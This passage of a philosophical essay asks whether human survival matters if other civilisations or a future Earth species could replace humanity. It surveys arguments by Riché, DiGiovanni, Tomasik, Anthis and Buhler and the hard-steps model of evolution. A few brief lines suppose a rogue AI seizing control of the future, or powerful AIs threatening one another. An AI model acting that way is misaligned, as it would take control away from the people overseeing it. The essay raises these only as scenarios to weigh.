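Riché multiplies his conclusions together. His best estimate is that other civilisations would take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used. The figure comes from models of how common such civilisations are and from a contested theory of rational choice. In a written debate with other researchers, Riché acknowledged that the claim may be "pretty incorrect" under the main rival theory (Tremlett, 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*).

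The other estimate is that another civilisation would get 90% as much value from each unit of resources as humanity would. Multiplying the two gives 0.756, so if humanity never reached space, about three quarters of the value of its future would come about anyway.

In the formula H − p·s·N, the 84% replaces p·s as a whole because it already includes the chance that nobody comes. If N is 0.9H, the gain from survival is H − 0.84 × 0.9H, or about 0.24H. The gain would be H in an otherwise empty universe.

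The 90% is a guess, and Riché calls it speculative. He actually thinks the figure lies between 95% and 99%, and he lowers it to be slightly conservative. The gain from survival, as a percentage of H, varies with both inputs:

| N as a share of H | p·s = 0.2 | p·s = 0.5 | p·s = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 58% |
| 90% | 82% | 55% | 24% |
| 100% | 80% | 50% | 16% |

How good the replacement would be hardly matters when replacement is unlikely, but it matters a lot at Riché's value of p·s. Someone who thinks other lineages would do half as well as humans gets more than twice his figure for the gain.

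Riché assumes for simplicity that H and N are both positive, and this assumption matters more than it seems to. Suppose the human future contains 51 units of good and 49 of bad, and another lineage's contains 50 of each. The two futures are almost the same, but H is 2 and N is 0, so N is 0% of H. Very similar civilisations can therefore have expected values that are far apart in percentage terms. A figure like 90% is much more plausible for someone who thinks the good in a settled universe would greatly exceed the bad.

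If the estimate is right, it mainly affects priorities. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. In an otherwise empty universe, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth 0.01H and making the human future 1% better is worth 0.009H, so the two are about equal. With Riché's numbers, the value of the extra percentage point of survival falls to about 0.0024H, while the value of the 1% improvement stays the same and is now nearly four times as large. In Tremlett's symposium, Will MacAskill said that this kind of reasoning had inclined him towards improving the future for some time, but that it should reduce the value of preventing total extinction by a factor of ten at most. Riché agreed. A larger reduction would require replacements to be more common than he now believes, for example because intelligence would quickly evolve again on Earth.

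### Tabarrok's appeal to impartiality

Tabarrok reaches a similar conclusion through an ethical argument, addressed to people who care about the distant future as much as the present and think that animals and extraterrestrials matter morally. He argues that if astronomers found a civilisation on a nearby planet, there would probably be billions of civilisations in the galaxy, and most of what humanity gained by expanding would come at the expense of others who could have used the same space. Anyone who already rejects favouritism towards their own species would then find it hard to prefer humans without what Tabarrok calls "planetism". He allows that producing more moral value from the same energy would be a less arbitrary reason to prefer humans, but sees too little evidence to expect that they would.

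He also says that humanity's future would become a vanishingly small part of all the value in the universe. That would be true, but human extinction would be just as large a loss even if a billion civilisations flourished in places humans could never reach.

Tabarrok thinks the discovery should make people more willing to take risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose a cautious path leads to a future worth 60, and a bold one has an equal chance of leading to a future worth 100 or to extinction. If extinction leaves the universe empty, the bold path is worth 50 and the cautious path is better. If extinction leaves a successor with an expected value of 40, the bold path is worth 70. Tabarrok infers that technologies such as AI and biotechnology, which might bring either utopia or ruin,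 would look better than they do now. This holds only for disasters that spare the successor. An engineered pandemic probably would spare it, but a disaster that also ruined other lineages' prospects would be as bad as before.

### Christiano on successors

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Paul Christiano imagines a catastrophe that kills every animal larger than a lizard. He guesses that the lizards' descendants would eventually reach space, and says he is "inclined to be pretty happy if the lizards take our place". He would still prefer humans to do it. He thinks the lizards would want very different things and might create quite a different world. He thinks one of the most important open questions in philosophy is which other value systems we should be happy to see replace our own.

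He adds that he would rather let the lizards take over than run a significant risk of extinction, apparently meaning extinction that leaves no successor. This puts a rough limit on how much worse he thinks they would be. Someone who prefers certain replacement to a 10% chance of an empty universe and a 90% chance of a human future must think N is more than 90% of H. If they would choose the lizards only when the risk reached 50%, N could be as low as half of H. Christiano doesn't say how large a risk he has in mind.

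Two of his other views help explain this attitude. In his 2013 essay *Why might the future be good*, Christiano expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present because competition favours patient agents over selfish ones. That reasoning applies to lizards as well as to people. He also respects the values other agents reach through reflection, so if the lizards kept reflecting on theirs, he could welcome a world he wouldn't have designed himself.

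Both steps are open to doubt. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of the 2013 essay, points out that Christiano needs the people who care about the long term both to win influence and to share his values. It rejects both premises and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good. The premise about shared values is even harder to defend for another species, because a patient species could have almost any goal. A lizard that plans a million years ahead might be pursuing something we would find worthless, and its success would then seem good only if we shared Christiano's regard for other agents' values.

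A related dispute is whether humans would recover from a catastrophe that killed most of them. Some people concerned with the far future believe that any surviving population would eventually rebuild, with much the same long-run prospects as before. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead argues against relying on this, because science, democracy and religious tolerance have advanced in the last few centuries as at no other time, and nobody knows quite why. He compares us to someone looking after a sapling without knowing how saplings work, who can't be sure that cutting off 40% of its branches won't affect its eventual growth.

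The historians he consulted disagreed. David Christian thought that something like industrialisation was bound to happen once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. He noted that four regions with little contact between them had developed along similar lines, though at different speeds. Joel Mokyr thought that modern technology depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, and that without it other countries would never have produced computers or antibiotics.

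If Mokyr is right, a new species might never reach space. If moral progress is equally accidental, a species that did reach space might do so without it. Beckstead thinks today's conditions are favourable by historical standards, which is a reason to keep the civilisation we have rather than start again. But if progress is this fragile, surviving humans could lose it too, which is a reason to be less confident about H. Beckstead guesses that recovery is considerably more likely than not.

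### Steering the future

Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker who took part in Tremlett's symposium, finds the similarity hypothesis implausible. He says he has at least some control over what humans do in the future and can steer it towards the outcomes he judges best, but has no control over what extraterrestrials do. He also thinks the best futures are far better than the middling ones, so steering could matter a great deal.

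Riché replies that his hypothesis is about *expected* value, while John is talking about *marginal* value. The expected value of a civilisation's future already includes its own members' attempts to improve it, and the marginal value is the difference made by one more attempt. Suppose every civilisation has altruists who raise the value of its future from 90 to 100. Human altruists can help only the human future, but the extraterrestrials have their own altruists, whose efforts are already included in the 100. So humans' ability to steer the human future is no evidence that H is higher than N.

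Riché is right about his hypothesis, but John has a point about what to do in practice. Someone who helps prevent extinction can go on to help improve the future, which they could not do if humanity died out. Suppose H and N are both 100 and p·s is 0.84, so the gain from survival is 16. If survival also lets a group raise H to 110, and the original 100 did not already include this improvement, the gain is 26. A 10% improvement in the future raises the gain from survival by more than 60%, because the gain is a small difference between two large numbers.

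That helps only people with substantial influence, and few groups could add a tenth to the value of the whole human future. Extraterrestrial altruists would also steer towards what they judge best. If they agree with John about what is best, their steering is as good as his. If they disagree, his reason for preferring a human future is that humans are more likely to share his values, which repeats Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument.

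John's contrast is also less sharp for a successor on Earth. *Sending a message to the future* (Christiano 2018) proposed leaving carefully chosen information for whatever intelligent species might evolve after us. Christiano calculated that a programme costing about $10 million could reduce the badness of extinctions not caused by AI by about 1 part in 300, though he later came to think $100 million was a more realistic cost. In the interview, he and Wiblin discuss sending warnings about dangerous technologies, advice on keeping the peace and the philosophy that people now think most important. It would be hard to mark a spot that someone could find after hundreds of millions of years, since most of today's surface will be deep underground by then. The message's influence would be slight and uncertain, but it would be a way of raising N.

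MacAskill had a different objection. Suppose humanity's future is worth V, but a concerted effort could raise this to V+ or lower it to V−. It then seems arbitrary to say that the average extraterrestrial future is worth V rather than V+ or V−. He thinks we should ask how humanity's prospects compare with those of a randomly chosen civilisation. If people can deliberately change the value of the future, they should also be able to form a reasonable view about whether they are doing better or worse than most civilisations.

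Riché answered that this is not a serious problem as long as the three values differ by less than about 1%. He expects larger differences only once people understand the effects of their actions much better, as they might if they were choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. That may be true of what any one person can do now, but MacAskill was describing what everyone could do together. Riché's model assigns a value of 1 to the future of a civilisation whose AI has good aims and 0 to the future of one whose AI doesn't. If collective effort can greatly change the odds of a good outcome, civilisations that make the effort have much better prospects than those that don't. We can investigate whether humanity is making that effort, and the answer could move H well away from the average.

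### Humanity as something worth keeping

Riché, Tabarrok and Christiano all judge a lineage by what it would do with the future. On another view, humanity is valuable in itself, and an equally happy replacement would not make up for its loss. Mogensen attributes a view of this kind to the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, who stress the importance of conserving valuable things that already exist. Someone who loves an ancient forest, for example, would not agree to clear it for a new one that was just as beautiful. Frick thinks humanity's value likewise calls for preserving it, whatever might take its place.

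Samuel Scheffler starts from what people care about now. He asks us to imagine that everyone alive will have a life of normal length but that no more children will ever be born. Many things people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then lose much of their point, because our projects and traditions depend on others to continue them. A lizard civilisation 200 million years from now could be very happy without continuing any of them.

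A reader of Tabarrok's essay suggests that each lineage may have kinds of experience that no other would ever have, and that a galaxy with several lineages might be richer and more resilient than one with a single culture. If so, the disappearance of one lineage is a loss even when another fills the space equally well. The reader admits that more variety could also mean more conflict.

To put this on the same scale as the rest, one can write the gain from survival as H + K − p·s·N, where K is the value of humanity's continuing to exist. If replacement were certain and complete, and N were equal to H, the gain would be K. But K doesn't grow with the number of galaxies settled, because there is only one humanity however far it spreads. Since enormous populations dominate H and N, K would decide the question only if H and p·s·N almost cancelled. Many people who hold the view would reject this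 sum and say that we have a reason to preserve humanity that no amount of welfare elsewhere can replace.

This preference favours what already exists over what only might exist, which makes it less open to the charge of planetism than it might seem. An octopus civilisation that existed today would have the same claim, as would any existing extraterrestrials. The view therefore gives humans a reason to survive but no reason to take space that others could use, and a small humanity that stayed on Earth would satisfy it. However, a person can value humanity for its own sake and still conclude that its future would contain too much suffering to be worth having.

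## The argument that human survival may not be good, even compared with replacement

Anthony DiGiovanni doubts that preventing human extinction makes the far future better in expectation. In a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni argues that they give suffering too little weight, overestimate how easily future people will create things of value, and haven't shown that a replacement would be bad enough to make human survival the lesser evil. DiGiovanni does not claim that extinction would be good, but concludes that people who care about the far future should work on improving its quality rather than on preventing extinction.

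### When happiness cannot make up for suffering

Brauner and Grosse-Holz add up welfare across all beings and let happiness cancel suffering. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that this leads to what he called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. One hypothetical world has 10 billion people with wonderful lives, worth 100 units of welfare each, for a total of 1 trillion. A second has 20 billion people whose lives are nothing but agony, at −100 each, and 4 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. The second world's total is −2 trillion plus 4 trillion, or 2 trillion, so anyone who simply adds up welfare must prefer it to the first.

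DiGiovanni finds this unacceptable and thinks a world where everyone flourishes can't be worse than one with vast numbers in agony, whatever else the second world contains. Giving suffering somewhat more weight doesn't solve the problem. If each unit of suffering counts ten times as much, the agony comes to −20 trillion, and 22 trillion barely good lives again make the second world better. DiGiovanni therefore defends stronger views, on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering.

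Those views also have the awkward implication that, at some point on the scale of pain, one person's slightly worse pain matters more than slightly milder pains felt by any number of people. DiGiovanni replies that the step-by-step reasoning behind this objection also leads to fanaticism, the willingness to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Arrhenius also proved that five principles about the value of populations, each very hard to deny, can't all be true. Every theory therefore violates at least one, and DiGiovanni thinks we should be very unsure which to give up.

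The choice matters because a mostly happy future could still contain a great deal of misery. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* describes a future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, but the unhappy outnumber all the people who have ever lived by 100 trillion to one. If the happy and the unhappy feel equally strongly, someone could count suffering a billion times as heavily as happiness and still think this future good. On the views DiGiovanni defends, it would be terrible if the unhappy beings suffered intensely enough. So someone with a suffering-focused view can be optimistic about the human future, unless extreme suffering is likely and their view holds that nothing can compensate for it.

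### Why suffering may be easier to produce

DiGiovanni also has an argument for people who don't hold suffering-focused views. Many of them think a good life needs several things at once, such as happiness, knowledge, friendship and contact with reality. They wouldn't plug into the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give them any experiences they liked. Suffering doesn't seem to need such a combination to be bad. DiGiovanni cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks a world of mindless pleasure would be good but not very good, while a world of intense physical pain would be vastly worse than nothing. If that is right, a future that goes somewhat wrong may lose most of its value while still containing just as much suffering.

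Suppose that 3% of possible futures get the whole combination right and are ideal, while the other 97% are slightly bad, worth −10 each. If an ideal future is worth 1,000, the average value is 0.03 × 1,000 − 0.97 × 10 = 20.3. If it is worth 200, the average is −3.7. The argument lowers H, but whether H becomes negative depends on how good the rare ideal futures are.

If value is complex and suffering is simple, N is lower as well, perhaps by more than H is. A civilisation with alien aims would then miss most of the value and, as DiGiovanni acknowledges, might produce nearly as much suffering. Suppose the human future contains 10 units of value and 8 of suffering, and another lineage's contains 2 and 8. Then H is 2 and N is −6. Someone who accepts this account of value should be less enthusiastic about the human future but also more worried about replacement.

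Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept another, biological reason to expect pain to come more easily than pleasure, which they credit to the researcher Carl Shulman. Animals escape painful things quickly and linger over pleasant ones, so pain has to be more intense to teach as much in less time. A single injury can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. Pleasure also has to wear off, since an animal that enjoyed eating indefinitely would never stop. These pressures shaped every creature whose feelings we know anything about, but they wouldn't apply to minds that people design. The imbalance is therefore a good reason to worry about spreading wild animals, but a weaker reason to worry about digital minds.

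### What settlement might contain

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) describes how space settlement could multiply suffering even if humans kept control of it. People might fill other planets with wildlife, and most wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. Scientists might simulate evolution on countless planets, and military planners might simulate wars in such detail that the simulated soldiers could feel pain. Large computer systems might rely on learning programs that resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer.

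He puts the chance that human settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. This estimate leaves out happiness, so it isn't the probability that H is negative. A future with slightly more suffering and far more happiness would count towards the 70%.

Human survival might also reduce suffering on Earth. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* distinguishes human extinction from the end of all life, since wild animals would go on suffering if only humans disappeared. Future people might use biotechnology to help these animals. DiGiovanni considers this one of the best reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humans to survive, but thinks the scale of space outweighs it. Even a one-in-a-million chance that people spread wildlife over a million Earth-sized planets adds, in expectation, as much wildlife as the Earth has now. Tomasik makes a similar point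 about energy, since life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's light. A civilisation that used the rest to run minds could increase total suffering even if it rescued every suffering animal within reach, unless those minds suffered very little.

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Anthis (2022) tries to weigh all the considerations together. The favourable ones include moral progress and the benefits of cooperation. The unfavourable ones include the possibility that most beings who can suffer will lack the power to protect themselves, and that powerful agents might threaten to cause suffering, for example by torturing simulated copies of a rival. Some evidence, such as factory farming, counts on both sides. People didn't develop it to hurt animals, which suggests that their intentions are better than their effects, but they could end it and choose not to.

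Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time, weakly positive 30% of the time, and almost never highly positive. These percentages are how often the methods gave each result, not probabilities that the future will be bad. Adding up Anthis's own scores gives −7, while treating each score as a power of two gives an average of −410. Since the scores are intuitive guesses and many of the arguments overlap, the exercise mainly makes Anthis's own view explicit. Anthis also lists the value of a future without human expansion, but leaves open whether it is positive or negative.

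### How much worse a replacement must be

Someone who thinks H is negative might still want humans to survive if N is worse. DiGiovanni works out how much worse it has to be. Let human settlement be worth −1 and settlement by another lineage be worth −x. If humans survive, the outcome is −1. If they die out, the expected outcome is −p·x. Survival is better only if −1 is greater than −p·x, which means

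**x > 1/p**

Replacement must be more than twice as bad as human settlement if p is 0.5, and more than ten times as bad if p is 0.1.

Late arrival raises the bar, because a species that reaches fewer galaxies will do less harm even if it treats each one worse. With the recovered share included, the condition becomes x > 1/(p·s):

| Replacement probability (p) | s = 1 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
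| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.5 | 20 |

A pessimist who accepted Riché's estimate of 0.84 for p·s would favour survival if they thought replacement was more than about 1.2 times as bad. For Ana, the pessimist in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, x was only about 0.7, so she would not favour survival at any probability of replacement.

Tomasik had earlier made much the same calculation. If extraterrestrials would cause twice as much suffering as humans, human survival is better when p is above 0.5. But competition or a rogue AI might take control away from humane people. If there is an even chance of this, and the result would be as bad as extraterrestrial settlement, the expected harm from human survival rises from 0.5 to 0.75 (counting extraterrestrial settlement as 1), and p has to be above 0.75. If extraterrestrials are equally likely to lose control, and any settlement out of control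 is twice as bad as an ordinary extraterrestrial one, the expected harm is 1.25 for humans and 1.5 for extraterrestrials, so p has to be above 0.83. Tomasik thought a probability above 0.75 was hard to defend, but remained unsure whether human survival would be better or worse overall.

Because x compares averages, a small chance of a terrible replacement can matter a lot. If another lineage has a 90% chance of being exactly as bad as humans and a 10% chance of being 20 times as bad, x is 2.9. That is enough to favour survival at p = 0.5 but not at p = 0.1. But humans might also be the terrible lineage, so a pessimist who wants humans to survive needs a reason to think the worst outcomes are more likely from another lineage than from humans.

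### Whether humans are better than the alternatives

DiGiovanni doesn't think the evidence robustly supports expecting humans to do better than a replacement. In humanity's favour, people have widened their moral concern from their own tribes to humanity in general and partly to other animals. Against this, factory farming has grown exponentially, and the nineteenth and twentieth centuries saw repeated genocides. DiGiovanni also cites the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's claim that humans are unique among primates in their degree of proactive aggression, meaning planned rather than impulsive violence.

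Most of this evidence is about H, not x. Factory farming shows that people will inflict enormous suffering for a modest benefit, but another technological species might do the same. Wrangham's observation does compare humans with other animals, but none of those animals has built a civilisation. Tomasik writes that humans seem much more empathetic than the average animal, probably because of parental care and trade, but that any technologically advanced species would presumably share some of these traits.

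One reader of DiGiovanni's critique suggested that the civilisations that settle the most space won't be typical. Those that want to spread life whatever its quality will expand more readily than compassionate ones, which may hesitate, so a replacement may be worse than the average civilisation. DiGiovanni thought this reasonable but wondered whether evolution can produce beings who want to maximise life as such, since it didn't do so with humans. The same pressure would also favour the human groups keenest to expand. The reader later added that compassion might be dangerous in a conflict between powerful AIs, because opponents could threaten a compassionate AI by creating suffering.

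### Relieving suffering that already exists

Human descendants might find suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz made a rough estimate of how much difference this could make to someone who cares only about reducing suffering and other bad things. They assumed a 20% chance that there are already beings or things out there that we would care about. In that case, they supposed, 25% of altruistic effort would go to relieving what is bad. They also assumed that altruistic effort would exceed anti-altruistic effort, meaning effort directly opposed to our reflected values, by 40 to 1. DiGiovanni kept everything except this ratio:

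| Altruistic to anti-altruistic effort | Share relieving suffering | Share creating suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 0.2 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/40) ≈ 5% | 1/40 = 2.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.2 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/10) = 4.5% | 1/10 = 10% |

At a ratio of 40 to 1, humans relieve twice as much suffering as they create, but at 10 to 1 they create more than twice as much as they relieve. DiGiovanni regards 10 to 1 as the highest reasonable figure, because people who mean to help may spread life and thereby increase extreme suffering. The two amounts are equal at about 20 to 1, and no one has evidence precise enough to say whether the true ratio is higher or lower. The other inputs are equally uncertain. If the chance that there is something out there to help is 50% instead of 20%, the share relieving suffering at 10 to 1 rises to about 11%, and human survival again comes out slightly ahead.

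A more serious problem is that the estimate leaves out new suffering that nobody intends. It counts only deliberate opposition to our values as harmful, even though Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most of the suffering humans cause comes from indifference. It would omit, for example, sentient digital workers whose owners didn't care about them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also acknowledge that the 5% is an upper bound, because the universe may not contain enough suffering to absorb so much effort.

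The suffering might also be of an unfamiliar kind. Tomasik puts the chance at perhaps 10% that, after enough reflection, he would see suffering in physical processes throughout much of the multiverse. If people could easily re-engineer those processes, he expects most would agree to do so. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that he has also argued that future people who came to care about fundamental physics would probably make it livelier, which he would oppose.

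### Leaving the decision to our descendants

Nick Bostrom and Will MacAskill have both made versions of the argument that uncertainty about H is a reason to keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz and their critics agree that this argument adds little.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, argues that our descendants would seldom be both able and willing to stop a bad future, because people that wise, powerful and well coordinated would seldom be heading for one in the first place. In the most worrying futures, powerful people are unwise or can't coordinate, so they wouldn't use the option to change course.

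Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with four equally likely cases. On reflection, we might conclude that a suffering-focused view is right or that a balanced one is, and in either case the people who control the future might be indifferent or good.

| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

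The average is −3.75. If good people can decline to settle space, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. The worst case is still −100 because indifferent people would settle space anyway.

Anthis adds that the argument is circular, because the original worry was that humanity would use its options badly. Space settlement may also be impossible to stop once self-replicating probes have spread. Even so, a surviving civilisation has a wider range of possible futures than an extinct one, which Anthis accepts as some reason to prefer survival.

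### How far these doubts go

One reply, from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, is that the good futures could outweigh the bad ones, since people would create happiness on purpose and most suffering only by accident. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future with 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering, and a 90% chance of one with 10 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, H is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × (10 − 20) = 91. If suffering counts six times as much, H falls to 1, and at seven times it is −17. The reply works against moderate pessimism, but it can't persuade someone who thinks happiness never makes up for extreme suffering.

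Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that moral uncertainty favours survival. This is true for someone who starts out as a committed pessimist, but DiGiovanni points out that it moves optimists the other way. For example, someone who gives 80% credence to a view on which H is 100, and 20% to a view on which it is −100, gets an average of 60, assuming the two views measure value in comparable units. Even 1% credence in a view on which extreme suffering matters infinitely more than happiness would outweigh every other view. DiGiovanni doesn't draw this conclusion, because the same reasoning would let any absolute moral rule dominate every decision.

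Both sides also have reason to suspect bias. DiGiovanni notes that evolution would favour creatures who thought their lives worth living however much they suffered, and that people may avoid pessimistic views for fear of seeming ungrateful. Because dystopias are unpleasant to think about, Anthis worries more about optimism than pessimism in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the best ways of doing good. On the other hand, nobody can picture the happiness of 10³⁵ beings, so people may give it too little weight. Evolution may also have made us more afraid of pain than we should be, since one mistake could end an ancestor's line.

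In *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Jim Buhler (2025) argues that two well-informed people can consider every argument and still disagree about whether preventing extinction is good, because each has to weigh the arguments by intuition. Those intuitions might come from an evolved preference for having more humans around. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (2025), Buhler adds that our ancestors faced no evolutionary pressure to judge effects on the far future correctly. He says the argument challenges optimism but does not by itself support pessimism, since we may not know whether preventing extinction is good.

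In the discussion of the first essay, a reader named Cody objected that anyone can invent an evolutionary story for any belief. Cody added that many people see no particular value in creating happy lives, which would be odd if evolution had given us the opposite intuition. These are good objections to the idea that evolution made us optimists, but they don't affect Buhler's other premise, that nothing in our history trained us to judge the far future well.

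*Axiological Cluelessness (2025)* reaches a similar position from the record of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic predictions declined towards chance within about five years, whereas estimates of humanity's future value cover millions or billions of years. The preprint argues that if we are completely ignorant, we should think good and bad futures equally likely, which makes H zero. The same reasoning makes N zero, so the gain from survival is zero for any p and s. The remaining reason to prevent extinction is to protect the people alive at the time.

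However, someone can be bad at predicting events and still know something about which futures are more likely. The claim that people more often pursue what they value than what they hate doesn't depend on any trend continuing. The preprint allows for such principles but says they might stop holding. If there is only a 1% chance that this one holds, and good and bad futures otherwise balance, H falls to 1% of its original size, which is still astronomically large.

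In the continuing essay series *On Cluelessness*, Buhler has since discussed consequences that nobody has thought of. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity and never considered promoting science. We may be overlooking something just as important, and we can't assume that the unknown benefits and harms of our actions cancel out. This is also a problem for DiGiovanni's alternative, improving the future's quality, because almost any such work will change the chance of extinction too.

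### Why pessimists should not try to cause extinction

DiGiovanni argues strongly against anyone trying to raise the risk of extinction, even if they are convinced H is negative. Doing so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and people with different values have good reasons to cooperate. The attempt could also cause a catastrophe that humanity survives, but with worse prospects than before. Anyone's moral theory may be mistaken, and such actions are seriously wrong by common-sense morality.

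Tomasik recommends compromise. The people who develop advanced technology will probably hold most of the power, and he thinks that those who worry about suffering will achieve more as their allies than as their enemies. Suppose opposing settlement has a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering it would cause, while cooperating has a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it. Cooperation then prevents five times as much suffering in expectation. It would also let people enjoy the benefits of settlement, and it would still have been worthwhile if the pessimists turned out to be wrong about H.

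Interest in the quality of the future has grown, though not necessarily because more people have become pessimists. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observes that people concerned with the far future now pay more attention to risks from AI other than extinction. She suggests they may be responding to better prospects for aligning AI, the speed of AI progress and worries about American governance, and that social influences may also have contributed.

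## Would another technological species evolve on Earth?

Optimists and pessimists about the human future both need an estimate of p, the replacement probability. For a successor on Earth, p is the chance that another technological species evolves multiplied by the chance that it then leaves the planet. These are the last two chances in Tonn's test. The historians' disagreement about industrialisation bears on the second. The first depends on how much time is left for such a species to evolve and on how improbable human intelligence was.

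### How long evolution would have

The Sun brightens as it ages and will eventually end complex life on Earth in one of two ways. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain, reacts with rock and ends up buried under the sea. If a warmer climate greatly speeds up these reactions, they will remove so much of the gas that plants starve. Otherwise the gas will stay in the air and the plants will overheat.

*Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model to estimate when plants would die from lack of carbon dioxide or from heat. Plants would starve in 1.35 billion years if they need at least 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, or in 1.84 billion if some can live on 1 part per million. Heat would kill most land plants after 1.68 billion years and all of them after 1.87 billion. Scientists used to expect much less time, with an influential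 1992 estimate of 900 million years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) uses a simpler climate model and reaches a similar result of 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) adds reactions on the seabed and random changes in volcanic activity, and still finds that at least a billion years is likely.

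Animals may have less time than plants. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021) estimate in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* that oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for about 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years. A species like ours would need much more than 1%. People can't live permanently on less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88%, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024).

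Mammals may have even less time. The continents will merge in about 250 million years, and *Climate extremes likely to drive land mammal extinction during next supercontinent assembly* (Farnsworth, Lo and Valdes, 2023) predicts heat that would probably cause a mass extinction of mammals. Scientific American's *Pangaea Ultima, the Next Supercontinent, May Doom Mammals to Far-Future Extinction* reports that up to 92% of the Earth could become uninhabitable for them. Some mammals might survive in the rest, and other animals might tolerate the heat better. So 250 million years is a cautious estimate of the time left for a technological species to evolve among mammals, and a billion years is a generous estimate for animals of any kind.

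Humans took much less time than this to evolve from their nearest non-technological relatives:

| Starting point | Time from there to humans | Times this fits into 250 million years | Times this fits into 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 million years | 42 | 167 |
| Extinction of the dinosaurs | 66 million years | 4 | 15 |
| First vertebrates on land | 350 million years | 0.7 | 3 |
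| Early animals of the Cambrian period | 540 million years | 0.5 | 2 |

If another technological species took about as long to evolve as we did, there would be plenty of time, at least if other mammals survived. But the time we took may be a poor guide to how long it usually takes for such a species to evolve.

### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved in time even if it almost never did elsewhere. He also noticed that evolution took about 4 billion years to produce humans, which is of the same order as the Sun's lifetime, although evolution and the aging of stars have little to do with each other. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth, whereas if it normally takes far longer, the few observers who exist will tend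 to appear late in their star's life.

Carter explained the long wait by *hard steps*, evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes 100 billion years on average and planets stay habitable for 5 billion, it happens in time on about 4.9% of them, 2.5% in the first half of the habitable period and 2.4% in the second. So on the planets where the step happens, it is almost equally likely to happen at any time in that period. A step that took 100 trillion years on average would happen on a thousandth as many planets, but its dates would be spread out in the same way. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how hard a step was from when it happened.

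Now suppose that several hard steps must happen in order. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, every possible sequence of dates is about equally likely. With n steps, step k happens on average k/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period, and 1/(n + 1) of the period remains after the last step. Four steps in 5 billion years would happen on average at around 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years, with a billion left over. These average dates are evenly spaced even if one step is a million times harder than another, because all the steps had to happen before the habitable period ended.

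We can therefore roughly estimate the number of hard steps from how much longer Earth will stay habitable. Earth has had oceans for about 4.2 billion years. If it stays habitable for another billion years, the model suggests about four hard steps, compared with about two if it stays habitable for another 1.86 billion. Graham and colleagues also conclude that a longer future implies fewer hard steps.

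*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) tried to estimate how hard the steps to intelligence were from the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. The researchers first gave equal weight to every order of magnitude for the average waiting time, from minutes to 10¹⁰ billion years. They then updated on the dates, allowing for the fact that observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. With three or four transitions, more than 99% of the weight ended up on rates that gave intelligence less than a 1% chance of evolving in the Earth's lifetime.

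That figure depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates are evidence against very short waits, but they fit long waits and absurdly long ones about equally well, so the result mostly reflects how many absurdly long waits the model allowed to begin with. To put even 10% of the weight on rates that give intelligence a better than 10% chance, the three-step model would have to exclude any average wait longer than 40 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that cap unrealistically low, but this is a judgement about biology that the dates can't settle. The model gives good reason not to treat our own timetable as evidence that intelligence evolves easily, but it is much weaker as evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve.

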